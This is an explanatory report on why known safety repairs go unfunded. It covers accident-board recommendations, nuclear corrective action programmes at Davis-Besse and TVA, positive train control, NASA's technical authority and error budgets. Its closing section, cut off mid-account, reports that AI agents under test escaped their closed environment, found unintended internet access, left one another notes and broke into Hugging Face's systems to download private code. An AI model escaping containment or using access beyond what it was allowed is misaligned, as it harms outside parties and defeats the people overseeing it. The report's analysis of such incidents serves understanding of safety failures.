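HSSIB's group strongly favours writing recommendations with the people who will carry them out, partly to keep them within "the art of the possible". This should remove impractical ideas, but it also lets a manager talk investigators out of an expensive repair before anyone has written it down. Research across several industries, cited in *Exploring the "Black Box"*, has found that cost and other people's willingness to cooperate already influence what investigators recommend. Hibbert and colleagues suggest making investigations more independent.

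A report can reduce the danger by stating the full repair and its cost first, then any cheaper option and the risk it would leave. If managers choose the cheaper option, the record will show what they turned down.

### Clear requests that people refused

Somebody had already asked for a specific fix in the cases of the Richmond pipe, the shuttle's booster joint and automatic train protection, so clearer writing would not have got the work done. The quality of recommendations therefore explains more of the failure to fund remediation in hospitals than in refineries or at NASA.

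US aviation offers a larger set of examples because the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, publishes its correspondence with the organisations that receive its recommendations. In *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*, Roggow (2025) studied 187 recommendations issued between 2015 and 2019, most of them to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He sorted them by subject, used software to score the emotional tone of the letters, and corrected the results by hand.

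The letters were slightly positive in tone overall, and this changed little over the exchange. Strongly negative language was about twice as common where the board considered the response unacceptable. Roggow scored both sides' letters together, so much of the negative language may have come from the board. Some associations never replied.

Training was a theme in 35% of the recommendations that the board closed after an unacceptable response, compared with 20% of those it closed as acceptable. The way people interact with hardware was a theme in 14% and 26% respectively. If weak actions such as training were always more likely to be accepted, these differences would be reversed. However, the numbers are small, and Roggow did not test them statistically. A training recommendation to the FAA may also mean new rules for a whole industry, a much bigger request than a meeting on a hospital ward.

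Two of the board's clearest requests had very different results. In 2018 it urged the FAA to ban commercial open-door flights on which passengers wore harnesses they could not quickly release, and the FAA did so three days later. The board has also asked the FAA to require flight data recorders on charter and commuter aircraft. In January 2025, after repeating that request for the fifth time, it still rated the FAA's response unacceptable. Both requests name a specific change and a body with the power to order it, so vagueness cannot explain the difference. Cost may explain it, since recorders would cost many operators money while the ban affected a small trade, but Roggow did not code the reasons for refusal. He suggests that researchers look next at compliance costs and institutional conflicts of interest.

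## Whether tracking corrective actions gets them paid for

A corrective action programme's records could be a starting point for finding out why repairs go unfunded, because they show who accepted each action, when it was due, how often the date moved and how it ended. Each of the four explanations predicts a different pattern in these records.

| Explanation | What the record should show | What would count against it |
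|---|---|---|
| The repair was not worth its cost | Managers openly refuse actions that prevent little harm for the money | They also defer cheap repairs to serious hazards |
| Production pressure crowded it out | Dates slip when output is short or a shutdown overruns | Delays are just as common in quiet periods |
| People had accepted the fault | Staff extend the same action repeatedly with the same justification, and nobody disputes it | Engineers keep objecting |
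| The recommendation was too weak | Staff quickly close training and procedure changes, and few actions change equipment | Specific design changes also go unfunded |

These patterns overlap. If a committee defers a costly repair for the fifth time, in a busy year and without argument, the entry fits three rows of the table. Staff may also record a reason that colleagues will accept instead of the actual reason for the decision.

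Tracking should work best against forgetfulness, which is not one of the four explanations. A due date may help against production pressure if someone judges managers on whether they meet it, but it doesn't supply the missing staff or money. A reminder about a fault that people have accepted lets them reconsider it or accept it again. If recommendations are weak, tracking may only get them closed sooner.

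### How a nuclear plant handles a fault

US nuclear power has the most developed system of this kind, and the law requires it. Criterion XVI of Appendix B to part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations requires operators to have measures to ensure that "conditions adverse to quality", such as failures and defective equipment, "are promptly identified and corrected" (quoted in NRC, 2009). If a condition is significant, operators must also find its cause, act to prevent a repeat, and report the cause and the corrective action to the appropriate managers. The criterion does not define "promptly" in days or mention a budget.

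An employee who finds a fault writes a condition report, and a screening group ranks it. For a significant condition, the plant must track the actions meant to prevent a repeat, keeping them in the corrective action programme until they are complete, and then check that they worked. Staff must also correct an ordinary condition adverse to quality, but they can pass the work to the plant's work management system. Peeling paint in an office corridor would probably rank below both and never enter the programme.

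In work management, a planner writes a work order, finds the parts and people, and picks a date. Jobs that workers cannot do while the reactor is running wait for a refuelling outage, which may come only every two years. If the repair changes the plant's design, engineers must prepare a modification, and a committee decides whether to fund it and which outage to do it in. The funding decision therefore comes after the corrective action programme has accepted the problem, and the people who make it may have had no part in ranking the report.

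### What the inspectors see

The NRC's current inspection procedure, *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), took effect on 1 September. Inspectors review trends twice a year and examine seven to nine selected issues in depth. Every three years a team, usually of two people, spends a week reviewing the whole programme. Together these take about 130 to 160 hours a year at each site, not counting the time inspectors spend on corrective actions during other routine inspections.

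Inspectors check whether the plant ranked problems correctly and whether the finished work fixed the original fault. If staff deferred or cancelled a job in the work management system, inspectors can ask for the evaluation behind that decision and for the precautions taken in the meantime. They can also ask whether the plant assigned resources in line with the danger. One suggested interview question is how managers react when a safety concern threatens the production schedule.

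None of the steps has inspectors review the plant's budget or the committee that divides it. An inspector can therefore learn that managers deferred a repair, and judge whether the deferral was safe, without learning what the plant spent the money on instead. Inspectors also see only a small sample. Nine issues would be less than 1% of the actions at a plant that accepts 1,200 a year, although inspectors choose by risk and so are more likely to pick the dangerous ones.

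In 2001 the NRC deleted a requirement to review the collective risk of the maintenance backlog. Inspectors may still read backlog lists when they look for trends, but the deleted review addressed the danger that repairs may be reasonable to postpone individually but risky to postpone together. Suppose either of two pumps can cool the same equipment, and each has a worn bearing. Postponing the repair of one may be reasonable because the other works, and the same argument would justify postponing the other repair. If the two decisions are made separately, nobody may notice that both pumps are unreliable.

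### A shrinking backlog and a growing pile of work

Suppose a plant receives 100 corrective actions each month and has the money to complete 90, so the undone work grows by 10 a month. Managers then start moving 15 actions a month to another list, perhaps for "improvements" or "long-term maintenance". The tracked backlog now falls by 5 a month, even though the undone work still grows by 10.

If the plant began with 600 undone actions, after a year it has 540 in the tracked backlog and 180 on the other list, 720 in total. A chart of the backlog shows a 10% drop, although the plant has 20% more actions to complete.

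The transfers could still be sensible. If the other list is funded separately and staff complete 10 of its actions a month, the total stops growing. Someone who sees only the first chart can't tell whether this is happening. They also need to know how many actions remain open on every list and how many repairs the plant completes.

An overdue count is even easier to improve. Suppose 40 actions are overdue at the end of a quarter. The plant's managers can reduce the count to zero without making any repairs. They set new due dates for 25, downgrade 10 from six-month to two-year items, and close the last 5 because each now has a work order, even though the work hasn't been done.

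Any of these changes may be right. An extension makes sense if a part is late and the equipment is safe to run, and new measurements may justify a lower rank. Closing an action to a work order avoids tracking the same job twice, but a planner who clears out old work orders a year later may cancel one without knowing that it was the only record still tracking a safety repair. As safeguards, the plant can keep the original due date visible, record who approved each change of rank, and link the two records so that cancelling the work order reopens the action.

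### The hole in the reactor head at Davis-Besse

The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes what happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Oak Harbor, Ohio, whose managers thought its corrective action programme was working well.

The reactor vessel has a thick steel lid, called the head, and about 69 nozzles pass through it for the control rods. The cooling water contains boric acid. If a nozzle cracks, water escapes and leaves the acid behind, and under some conditions the acid corrodes carbon steel very quickly. On 5 March 2002, as workers withdrew a machine they had used to repair a cracked nozzle, the nozzle tipped to one side because acid had eaten away the steel that should have held it upright. The cavity went through all 6.63 inches of the head, down to a thin stainless steel lining. The lining had been holding in the reactor's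 pressure, although it was not designed to.

A structure around the head made the steel hard to see. Staff had to push cameras and cleaning tools through small drainage openings, called weep holes, at the base of the structure. On 21 March 1990 they requested a modification the manufacturer had proposed, which would cut several large access openings. The plant voided the request in September 1992, on the grounds that powerful cameras made the openings unnecessary and that workers had cleaned the head successfully in the last three outages. Staff made the request again in May 1994. Nobody cancelled this second request, but two committees that selected projects and outage work deferred it at least 11 times.

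In 1996 an engineer recorded that the weep holes allowed inspection of only 50–60% of the head. The committees said they deferred the openings because safety did not require them and some similar plants had not installed them. The task force concluded that cost was the main reason for the delay. Between 1991 and 2001 the plant's engineering budget fell by almost 60% after inflation, and its engineering staff fell from 218 to 123.

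### What the plant tracked instead

In 1993 the owners of reactors of this make told the NRC in a safety evaluation that operators would detect a leaking nozzle before the head lost much strength. Davis-Besse opened a tracking item for the evaluation, and staff closed it by stating that they would do proper visual inspections during the 1994 outage. In March 1994 an engineer filed a report questioning the closure. Staff closed his report in May, reasoning that the existing inspections were good enough and that the NRC had only recommended better ones.

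In 1996 staff found rust-coloured deposits on the head and opened another report. It stayed open for nearly three years, and they closed it partly on the assumption that dry boric acid would not corrode a hot head. Staff already had reason to doubt such assumptions. In 1992 they had found a leak at a pipe connected to the head but kept the plant running for about a year because they expected negligible corrosion. By then the acid had eaten away more than an inch of metal.

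Another leak in 1998 corroded the nuts on a valve, and the NRC took enforcement action. The plant's response included an hour of training that covered the signs of corrosion and had a test question about them. Some people who later worked on the head had missed the training, and some who attended still did not recognise red or brown deposits as a sign of corroding steel.

During the 2000 outage, inspectors heard on the video recordings described "mountains" of boron on the head. Workers washed it for a day. Then somebody removed the equipment without consulting the engineer in charge, and the head went back onto the reactor on schedule with deposits still on it. The completed work order recorded that the job was done "without deviations". The plant's quality auditors praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning the head thoroughly, but they relied on a condition report and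 did not look at the head or the recordings.

The programme did get some work paid for. Acid from the leaks clogged the coolers that controlled the air temperature around the reactor, and workers cleaned them 28 times between November 1998 and May 2001. The responsible engineer filed the request for the next cleaning as soon as each one was finished. Iron oxide and acid also fouled the leak detectors' filters, so the plant installed air filters and moved the detectors' sampling points. A 2001 report on the fouling mentioned a plan to find the leak, but staff did not create an action to track the plan.

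These jobs kept the reactor running, and a count of completed work orders would have included every cooler cleaning. Staff also left some problems out of the programme. Engineers told the task force that the person who reported a problem often had to solve it, on top of an already heavy workload. Tracking then discourages reporting, so a small backlog may mean only that people have stopped reporting problems.

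### Seven more weeks

In the spring of 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around several nozzles, which could eventually cause them to break off. The NRC asked the most vulnerable plants, including Davis-Besse, to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which operated Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for the plant's refuelling outage the following spring.

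The NRC drafted an order to shut the reactor down by the end of the year. FirstEnergy then supplied more information, and the NRC let the reactor run until 16 February 2002, provided that the company took extra precautions and examined every nozzle. The compromise allowed 47 more days of operation with what turned out to be a hole in the reactor head.

The task force made 51 recommendations to the NRC, whose senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The task force wanted inspectors to examine deferred modifications, repairs spread over several outages, and the influence of schedulers on outage work. In 2003 the NRC added a review of long-standing issues to its inspection procedure. The current version suggests looking back at least five years at problems that worsen with age, and gives boric acid deposits as an example. It took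 until 2009 for the NRC to be satisfied that FirstEnergy had dealt with the organisational problems.

### Which explanation fits

Each of the four explanations fits part of the Davis-Besse record. The hour of training was a weak action. The schedule cut short the cleaning in 2000. Staff put off fixing the leaks and excused them for so long that cleaning the coolers became routine. The committees' deferrals seem to reflect the cost test, since a modification with no safety benefit fails that test at any price.

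That judgement relied on the belief that deposits on a hot head were harmless. Nobody had tested this belief, yet the committees used it to refuse the openings that would have let staff check it. The planners at Richmond did much the same when they turned down inspections for lack of data.

Larger openings might not have prevented the damage. By 2000 the plant's staff had seen plenty of rust-coloured acid through the weep holes, and a senior manager had watched the video of the uncleaned head. People who thought the deposits harmless could still have thought so after seeing them through a larger opening. Davis-Besse shows that a plant can log a problem repeatedly over several years, in a system that the law requires and the regulator inspects, without paying for the repair. Like the shuttle accidents, it can't show how often tracked repairs go unfunded.

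### The case for a smaller programme

The US nuclear industry has argued that its corrective action programmes became too large. In a bulletin titled *Reduce Cumulative Impact from the Corrective Action Program*, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, proposed that plants reserve the formal programme for the most significant issues and handle lesser ones through simpler approved processes. The target date was December 2016. The institute said the change would cut administrative work and let plant managers use their judgement.

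The Utilities Service Alliance, a group of nuclear operators, reports that one member plant, Prairie Island, cut its corrective action backlog by 90%, and that another, Hope Creek, halved the number of root cause evaluations, its most thorough kind of investigation. A manager at Prairie Island said the smaller backlog let staff focus on more significant issues and resolve them promptly.

The argument is partly right, because paperwork and repairs take up the same engineers' time. In the earlier example, the plant receives 100 actions a month and completes 90. If each of the 15 actions it moves elsewhere would have needed 10 hours of forms and meetings, the move frees 150 hours. At 30 hours for a typical repair, that is enough for 5 more repairs, so the plant completes 95 actions a month and its undone work grows by 5 a month instead of 10. But the freed hours do not help fund a repair that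 needs $600,000 of capital, such as a new pipe.

Prairie Island's 90% could reflect finished repairs, cancelled minor actions, transfers to other lists or a mix of these. The Utilities Service Alliance attributes progress across its plants largely to creating fewer corrective actions and sending elsewhere those conditions that are not adverse to quality. The number of repairs Prairie Island completed before and after the change would be a better measure, but the Alliance does not report it.

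Critics of trimming worry, with some reason, that it hides work, because the screening group sorts a report at the beginning, when it knows least about the fault. At Davis-Besse, staff classed some significant problems as routine and treated cleaning the head as decontamination instead of safety work. Under a smaller programme, a similar mistake could send a dangerous fault to a list that managers seldom read. NRC inspectors are a partial safeguard because they can examine any system a plant uses to correct deficiencies, whatever the plant calls it, but they would have to find the fault among more lists.

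### A utility with no late maintenance

Two audits of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility with three nuclear plants, compare tracking figures with the work they represent. Both cover preventive maintenance, the scheduled upkeep of equipment, rather than corrective action. The results are still relevant because each maintenance task also has a due date, an owner and a deferral process.

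The first, the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Review of TVA's Nuclear Power Group Preventive Maintenance* (2013), could not establish how much maintenance was late. TVA supplied two sets of figures for 2012 and could not reconcile them. A deferral counted only if staff had marked it with a particular flag, which they often had not done, especially at the Browns Ferry plant. The figures fed into an index on the nuclear group's performance scorecard, but TVA calculated that the errors would not have changed the payout tied to the scorecard.

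The same audit examined a project to bring the maintenance schedule up to industry standards. The Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants had agreed to finish by the end of the 2011 financial year, but did not assign enough people. In April 2012 head office formally escalated the problem to senior managers, and the plants wrote a recovery plan. Sequoyah missed the plan's September deadline and then a new one in January 2013, which led to a second escalation and another plan. It eventually completed that phase, late again, and the delays increased contractor costs. TVA's own analyses attributed the delays to a lack of support from the sites because of newly emerging problems, much as Repenning and Sterman's model of the capability trap would predict. Although senior managers had been told the work was late, the plants still took a long time to assign enough people.

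Some evidence suggests that the effort helped. TVA's maintenance ratings improved from 2011 to 2012, and the share of hours its reactors lost to unplanned faults fell from 4.9% in the 2010 financial year to 1.7% in 2012. About two-thirds of that fall had happened by the end of the 2011 financial year, when the maintenance ratings were still mostly poor, so something else probably contributed.

Ten years later, the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *TVA Nuclear Preventive Maintenance* (2023) found that the plants generally did maintenance on schedule and had no late tasks in two years. But a task counts as late only if its grace period, typically a quarter of the maintenance interval, ends without an approved deferral. A pump due for a rebuild every four years would typically get an extra year, and TVA would count the rebuild as backlog only in the second half of that year. If managers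 approved a deferral before the year ended, the pump could go five years or more without a rebuild while the plant reported no late maintenance.

Browns Ferry deferred an average of 11 less-critical tasks a month. Staff there filed a report about the worsening trend in January 2021. By May the figures had improved, so they closed the report without taking any action. Sequoyah filed a similar report that September, put one person in charge of a plan to reduce deferrals, and marked the action complete in October. Through December 2022, both plants still generally had a worse record on these deferrals than comparable plants.

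Tracking may have worked for the most critical equipment. The three plants together deferred only three critical tasks in two years, whereas TVA had reported such deferrals as a concern in 2012. The auditors could not verify the historical figures, and staff could exclude tasks from the counts without recording why. But the data TVA sent to an industry body differed from its internal count by only one critical deferral in each of two months, so the low number is probably about right. A short list of tasks that everyone agrees are critical may be easier to protect than a long backlog.

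The remaining obstacles were mostly practical. Plants lacked parts, workers or permission to take equipment out of service, and some reports mentioned trouble getting money to replace obsolete equipment. One plant had not maintained certain critical circuit breakers for several years because it had no spares to replace any that failed a test, a problem that a due date could not solve. TVA started checking for slow-to-arrive parts 52 weeks ahead instead of 26, which should prevent some deferrals. It also removed the backlog of less critical tasks from one of its performance indexes, but that change alone does not complete any of the tasks.

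TVA later reported 12 unplanned nuclear outages between July 2024 and August 2025, according to WPLN News' *TVA's nuclear reactors shut down unexpectedly 12 times in a year*. None directly involved the reactors, and the count can't show whether deferred maintenance caused the outages.

Neither audit compares TVA with a similar utility that tracked its work differently, or records when managers committed money to each job. A plant could collect the second kind of evidence itself by recording, for each corrective action, when someone committed the money and who last deferred the work. At Davis-Besse, the 11 deferrals would then have appeared together as one request that had been unfunded since 1994.

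## Whether outside compulsion or reserved money gets repairs done

Tracking can show managers that they have deferred a repair 11 times, but they can still defer it again. Other remedies change who decides, or the consequences of refusing. An accident board can publish a recommendation and wait for a written reply, or a legislature can order the work. An organisation can also give a veto to engineers who have no production targets, set money aside for repairs, or halt new work when too much has gone wrong.

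### Recommendations that need a reply

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cannot order anyone to repair anything. It publishes the replies to its recommendations and rates each as acceptable or unacceptable. The transport secretary must reply in writing within 90 days. An agency can refuse a recommendation, but it has to give its reasons in public.

By the NTSB's own count, recipients accept most of its safety recommendations. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives an acceptance rate of 80% to 83% for every year from 1988 to 2008. The trade magazine ISHN reports a similar average for the more than 14,900 recommendations the board issued in its first 52 years.

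A high acceptance rate can hide long delays. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, closing a recommendation usually takes several years and sometimes much longer. After a crash in February 1996, the board asked the railway company CSX to install automatic braking. CSX finished the work under a legal deadline, and the NTSB (2021) closed the request as "acceptable action" almost 25 years after the crash.

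Closure figures can also leave out refusals that remain open. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* records 113 recommendations closed as acceptable that year and 12 as unacceptable, a success rate of 90%. But 197 others, all addressed to federal transport agencies or the Coast Guard, were open at the end of the year with responses the board considered unacceptable. The board closed only seven refusals by those agencies in 2025. At that pace, closing all 197 would take 28 years.

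*Up in the Air*, a journalistic investigation by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, examined the 1,396 recommendations that the NTSB had sent to the FAA, the aviation regulator, since 2000. Nearly a quarter had ended in action that the board found unacceptable or had been replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. Fifteen of those still open were more than ten years old. *Implementing Mitigations* (Jackman, 2018) reported a similar backlog in Canada, where 62 of the 598 recommendations the country's board had issued since 1990 were at least ten years old and not fully addressed in 2018.

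A safety recommendation can bring much of its intended benefit even when the NTSB rates the response to it unacceptable. In 2006 the pilots of Comair Flight 5191 tried to take off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 people died. The NTSB made 11 recommendations to the FAA, which carried out most of them. When the board closed two of the 11, it rated the FAA's response unacceptable because the FAA had applied the changes to airlines but not to other flights for hire.

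### Why agencies refuse

Randy Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, told the journalists that the agency has to show that a new rule is worth its cost, while the NTSB can recommend whatever it likes. Featherston and colleagues searched the correspondence on recommendations with unacceptable responses and found the word "cost" in 90 cases and cost-benefit analysis in at least 29. A letter can mention cost without giving it as the reason for refusing, so these counts are only a rough guide.

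In the seven refusals by federal agencies that the NTSB closed in 2025, the agencies mostly said that they had already dealt with the problem in another way. None cited cost. In one case the NTSB had asked the FAA to tell its inspectors about an accident and remind them of existing guidance on airlines going through mergers, high staff turnover or other upheavals. The FAA answered that it had covered the accident in a daily bulletin to staff, but the bulletin went out before the NTSB made its request and did not stress the guidance.

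A second bulletin would have cost almost nothing, so the cost test can hardly explain the refusal. The FAA may have thought the reminder was pointless, or it may have disliked reopening a finished item. Because it had to reply, it at least gave a reason that others could check. Few of the deferred repairs at Davis-Besse or Texas City received one.

### Britain's oldest open recommendations

Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) also relies on replies to its recommendations. Railway companies must tell the safety regulator what they have done about a recommendation, and the regulator should pass this on to RAIB or explain why nobody has acted. RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) lists 56% of the 219 recommendations made between 2021 and 2025 as closed, 30% as open and 13% as awaiting a response. The regulator judged the response to the remaining 1% insufficient.

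A recommendation can be closed because a company has justified doing nothing. After two passenger trains collided near Salisbury in 2021, RAIB asked Network Rail, which runs most of the country's track, to review the decision not to apply a newer design instruction to Train Protection and Warning System equipment it had already installed. The instruction was meant to make the system work better for faster trains. Network Rail did the review and decided that upgrading the whole network was not reasonably practicable. The regulator obtained further evidence on the cost-benefit analysis and treated the matter as closed, although RAIB remains concerned about the risk. RAIB (2026) lists the recommendation as implemented, which is accurate because it asked only for a review.

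Most recommendations from the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) are eventually closed. Hansard's *Rail Safety Recommendations* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in April 2026 that 117 of the more than 1,800 made since RAIB began were outstanding. One from a 2008 freight train collision was not closed until 2025. The oldest still open at the end of 2025 came from two accidents in 2011 and were the responsibility of the Department for Transport and the Health and Safety Executive rather than railway companies.

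Lord Pack, who raised the subject, said the department had told him that the rail regulator was responsible for getting the list done, but the regulator had told him that it wasn't responsible for some of it. A duty to reply is weakest in such a case, because each body can fulfil it by saying that the other is responsible.

### Positive train control

Positive train control (PTC) on American railways is a long-running test of what happens when a legal mandate follows recommendations. The equipment automatically stops a train before it hits another, takes a curve too fast, enters a work zone or runs through a wrongly set switch. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* traces the system's history up to September 2018.

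In 1970, after a collision at Darien, Connecticut, the NTSB asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to study whether it could require some form of automatic control where passenger trains meet other trains. In 1997 the NTSB asked for positive train control (PTC) on every line used by commuter or intercity trains. The FRA replied that the technology was expensive and that the expense could force cuts in passenger services and push travellers into less safe forms of transport. In 2004 the FRA reported to Congress that the costs of PTC exceeded its direct safety benefits, but predicted that it would become more affordable.

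On 12 September 2008 a commuter train ran head-on into a freight train at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, killing 25 people. Investigators believe the driver missed a red signal while texting. The crash broke a long stalemate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. finally has a system to prevent deadly rail accidents* (2021). Congress was already considering a bill, prompted partly by a 2005 crash that released chlorine and killed nine people, and the law requiring positive train control (PTC) took effect 34 days after Chatsworth.

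The law covered lines with regular passenger trains and busy freight lines carrying chemicals that are poisonous to inhale, and set a deadline of 31 December 2015. Most freight and commuter railways said they could not meet it. Congress extended the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railways that had installed the equipment by then. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* reports that the system was working on all 57,536 required miles by 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline.

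During the extra time, a derailment in Washington state in December 2017 and a collision in South Carolina in February 2018 each killed people on track where PTC was still being installed. Even so, the law got PTC installed within 12 years, after 38 years of recommendations had failed to do so.

### What the mandate bought

The railways spent roughly $15bn developing and installing PTC, according to Fortune (2023). In 2009 the FRA expected PTC to bring safety benefits of $90m a year and cost $850m a year to maintain, more than nine times the benefit. Spreading the $15bn over 20 years adds $750m a year, which brings the total cost to nearly 18 times the benefit, a far worse ratio than the one on which Britain refused automatic train protection.

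The NTSB investigated 154 accidents between 1969 and 2019 that PTC could have prevented. They killed 305 people, or about six a year, and injured 6,883. An older FRA estimate put deaths at a similar seven a year. The magazine Trains considers the death and injury totals a significant understatement, so the benefit of PTC may be larger than the FRA thought, but doubling it would still leave it far below the cost. Preventing a large chlorine release in a city might close that gap, though past accidents are a poor guide to how likely such a release is.

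PTC also cannot prevent most deaths on American railways. Of 7,695 rail deaths in the ten years to February 2016, the Congressional Research Service attributes 95% to trespassing or accidents at level crossings. Only 75 were passengers, and not all of them died in collisions or derailments. If the railways could fund only one large safety programme, better crossings might well have saved more lives than PTC.

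It is much harder to say what the railways gave up to pay for positive train control (PTC). Its estimated cost was close to a full year of their capital spending, and the Transportation Research Board's *Quick-Response Research on Long-Term Strategic Issues* notes that passenger agencies had to invest "immense resources", but neither fact shows which projects, if any, were cancelled.

A clearer loss is a more capable kind of train control, which tracks every train centrally so that dispatchers can run trains more efficiently and save fuel. No railway on the US national network was installing it in 2018, because of the extra cost and the difficulty of meeting the deadline. The FRA thought such systems could eventually bring business benefits of $4bn a year, although others dispute this. If the benefits were even half that, a slower mandate for the better system could have covered its own costs.

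Congress could also have ordered cheaper equipment first. In December 2013 a commuter train in the Bronx took a 30 mph curve at 82 mph, and four passengers died. Other commuter railways already had an older system that would have limited the train's speed.

Equipment also has to be set up properly once it is installed. After a deadly commuter train derailment in Japan in 2005, an audit found that the automatic control system on many curves would activate only at speeds too high to prevent a derailment, according to the Congressional Research Service.

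### An engineering authority outside the programme

After the Columbia accident, investigators wanted to take some decisions away from the people who managed the shuttle's schedule. They proposed an independent engineering authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements, grant or refuse every waiver, and decide what counted as an anomaly. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this plan, the control board could not have decided by itself in 2002 that the foam loss on STS-112 needed no anomaly report.

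The separate funding paid for the authority's own engineers and their analysis. The shuttle programme would still have had to pay for a new foam ramp, but it could not have kept flying with the old one unless the authority agreed. Under such a veto, managers weigh a repair against grounding the fleet instead of against other projects, which makes them much more likely to fund it.

NASA made its chief engineer the technical authority and gave named specialists "warrants" to rule on particular subjects. The task group that reviewed NASA's return to flight in 2005 accepted the agency's plan for the authority. That is weak evidence that the authority worked, because the investigators had asked only for a detailed plan before the next launch. In 2006 NASA replaced the system with one that worked through the engineering managers at its centres. This put decisions closer to people who knew the hardware,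 but it was less like the separate body the investigators had described.

A better test came in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching Discovery because foam might break off another part of the tank. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, decided to launch, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the orbiter. The two officials did not appeal. Discovery landed safely, but its landing was no better evidence of the size of the risk than the 24 safe shuttle flights before the Challenger accident.

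The process was still better than in 2002, because the objection reached the top of the agency and a named person publicly accepted the risk. But the final decision still belonged to someone with a schedule to meet, since Griffin was also responsible for finishing the space station before the shuttle retired.

### Money set aside for repairs

The invented plant could deal with the missed budget deadline by keeping $1m in reserve for repairs that arise from incidents. The relief line's design was ready in October, but the ordinary budget could not pay for it until after the April shutdown. With a reserve, the plant could commit the $600,000 that October. If the planners reopened the work list, workers could replace the line in April, five years earlier than under the ordinary budget.

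If unspent reserve money lapses in December, managers will look for ways to spend it in a quiet year and may choose repairs worth less than they cost. Letting the money carry over reduces that temptation. Head office might also cut the plant's maintenance budget by $1m because the plant now has a reserve. The plant would then do no more repair work than before, and it might skip the routine upkeep that prevents incidents.

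Money cannot buy staff or equipment that is not yet available. The federal government provided about $2bn in loans and grants for positive train control (PTC), mostly to commuter railways. In June 2018, PTC was running on only 2% of the passenger network, compared with 66% of the freight route miles that needed it. Many smaller railways were waiting for the large freight companies to develop a system they could copy. Some of the money had arrived only recently, so this case is not a fair test of reserved funds, but the lack of a working design would have delayed the railways even if the money had come earlier.

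### Error budgets

Companies that run online services often use a rule called an error budget, which engineers at Google developed. The company sets a target for reliability, such as working 99.9% of the time, and treats the remaining 0.1% as an allowance for failure, which is 43.2 minutes over 30 days. While some of the allowance remains, developers can release new features, which often cause failures. Once failures use it up, developers stop releasing features and work on reliability.

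Suppose a service fails for 30 minutes on day 5 and for 20 minutes on day 12. Those 50 minutes exceed the budget, so releases stop. Developers who would have been building features can now repair the service, and nobody has to ask a finance committee to fund the work. Production pressure usually works against repairs, but here anyone impatient for the next feature also has a reason to want the repair finished.

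If the company counts failures over the latest 30 days, the first failure drops out on day 35, leaving a total of 20 minutes. Releases can then resume even if nobody has fixed the cause. A stricter policy would keep the freeze until the team finishes the repair.

Executives can usually override the release freeze. Google's sample policy exempts urgent problems and security fixes, and refers disputes to the chief technology officer. Allowing some exceptions is sensible because delaying a release may also hurt customers, but an executive with sales targets may grant one whenever the freeze becomes expensive. NASA's launch constraint on the O-rings was a similar rule, and the head of the booster project kept waiving it.

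Error budgets suit failures that happen often and do limited harm. A month of data is useful for judging a website's reliability, but not for judging the relief line at the invented plant, which engineers there expect to cause a serious accident about once in 500 years. A refinery could count smaller warnings instead, such as the releases from the stack at Texas City, but staff would have a new reason not to report them, because each report would bring the plant closer to a halt.

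### Which obstacles each remedy removes

None of these remedies works equally well against all four explanations for unfunded repairs.

| Remedy | The repair is not worth its cost | Production pressure | People have accepted the fault | The recommendation is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public recommendation and reply | Lets outsiders check the reasons for refusal | Adds embarrassment, but no staff or money | An outsider keeps raising the fault | Little help, since a weak request is easy to accept |
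| Legal mandate | Can force poor value on everyone | Strong until the deadline moves | Strong, because the work no longer depends on what managers believe | Helps if the law names a result that inspectors can check |
| Independent authority | May demand repairs without weighing their cost | Strong if it can stop work | Strong, because people outside the programme have to agree | Can reject an inadequate fix |
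| Reserved money | Still needs a cost test | Supplies money, but not staff or shutdown time | No help, because nobody applies for the money | May pay for weak actions because they are quick |
| Error budget | Does not compare individual repairs | Strong while the freeze holds | Works only if the fault causes failures that somebody counts | A team may choose a quick fix to restart releases |

A mandate is the most powerful remedy in the table and the easiest to misdirect. Legislators respond more readily to highly visible disasters, such as Chatsworth, than to deaths that happen one at a time. In the Lords debate, a peer pointed out that about 1,600 people die each year on Britain's roads and 14 on its railways, yet only the railways have an accident investigation branch. Investigators cannot easily correct this imbalance, because their recommendations also start from particular accidents.

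Public bodies may also lack the money to comply or to enforce. State and local governments pay for most commuter railways, so much of the cost of the PTC mandate fell on their budgets. Two New York railways borrowed $967m from the federal government to meet it. The NTSB has a limited budget and so depends on the FAA's help in its investigations, Featherston and colleagues report, although the FAA receives most of the NTSB's aviation recommendations. In Britain, the minister told the Lords that five of the open rail recommendations were for her own government to carry out.

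## What AI labs' incident reviews found and promised in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, running programs and looking things up as it goes. These agents should have stayed in a closed test environment, but they got out. Between 11 and 13 July, they took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

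The incident did little harm compared with a refinery explosion, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot". In that respect it resembles the O-ring damage of 1985 more than the loss of Challenger. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline of the events leading up to the break-in, some of them timed to the minute.

### Six weeks of warnings

The earliest trace is from 20 April, when agents wrote a file to an internal service meant only to supply them with software. The report doesn't say that anyone noticed at the time. In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes on the same service, at first to ask for files they could not find. By 26 May, some had also found a way onto the internet that OpenAI had not intended.

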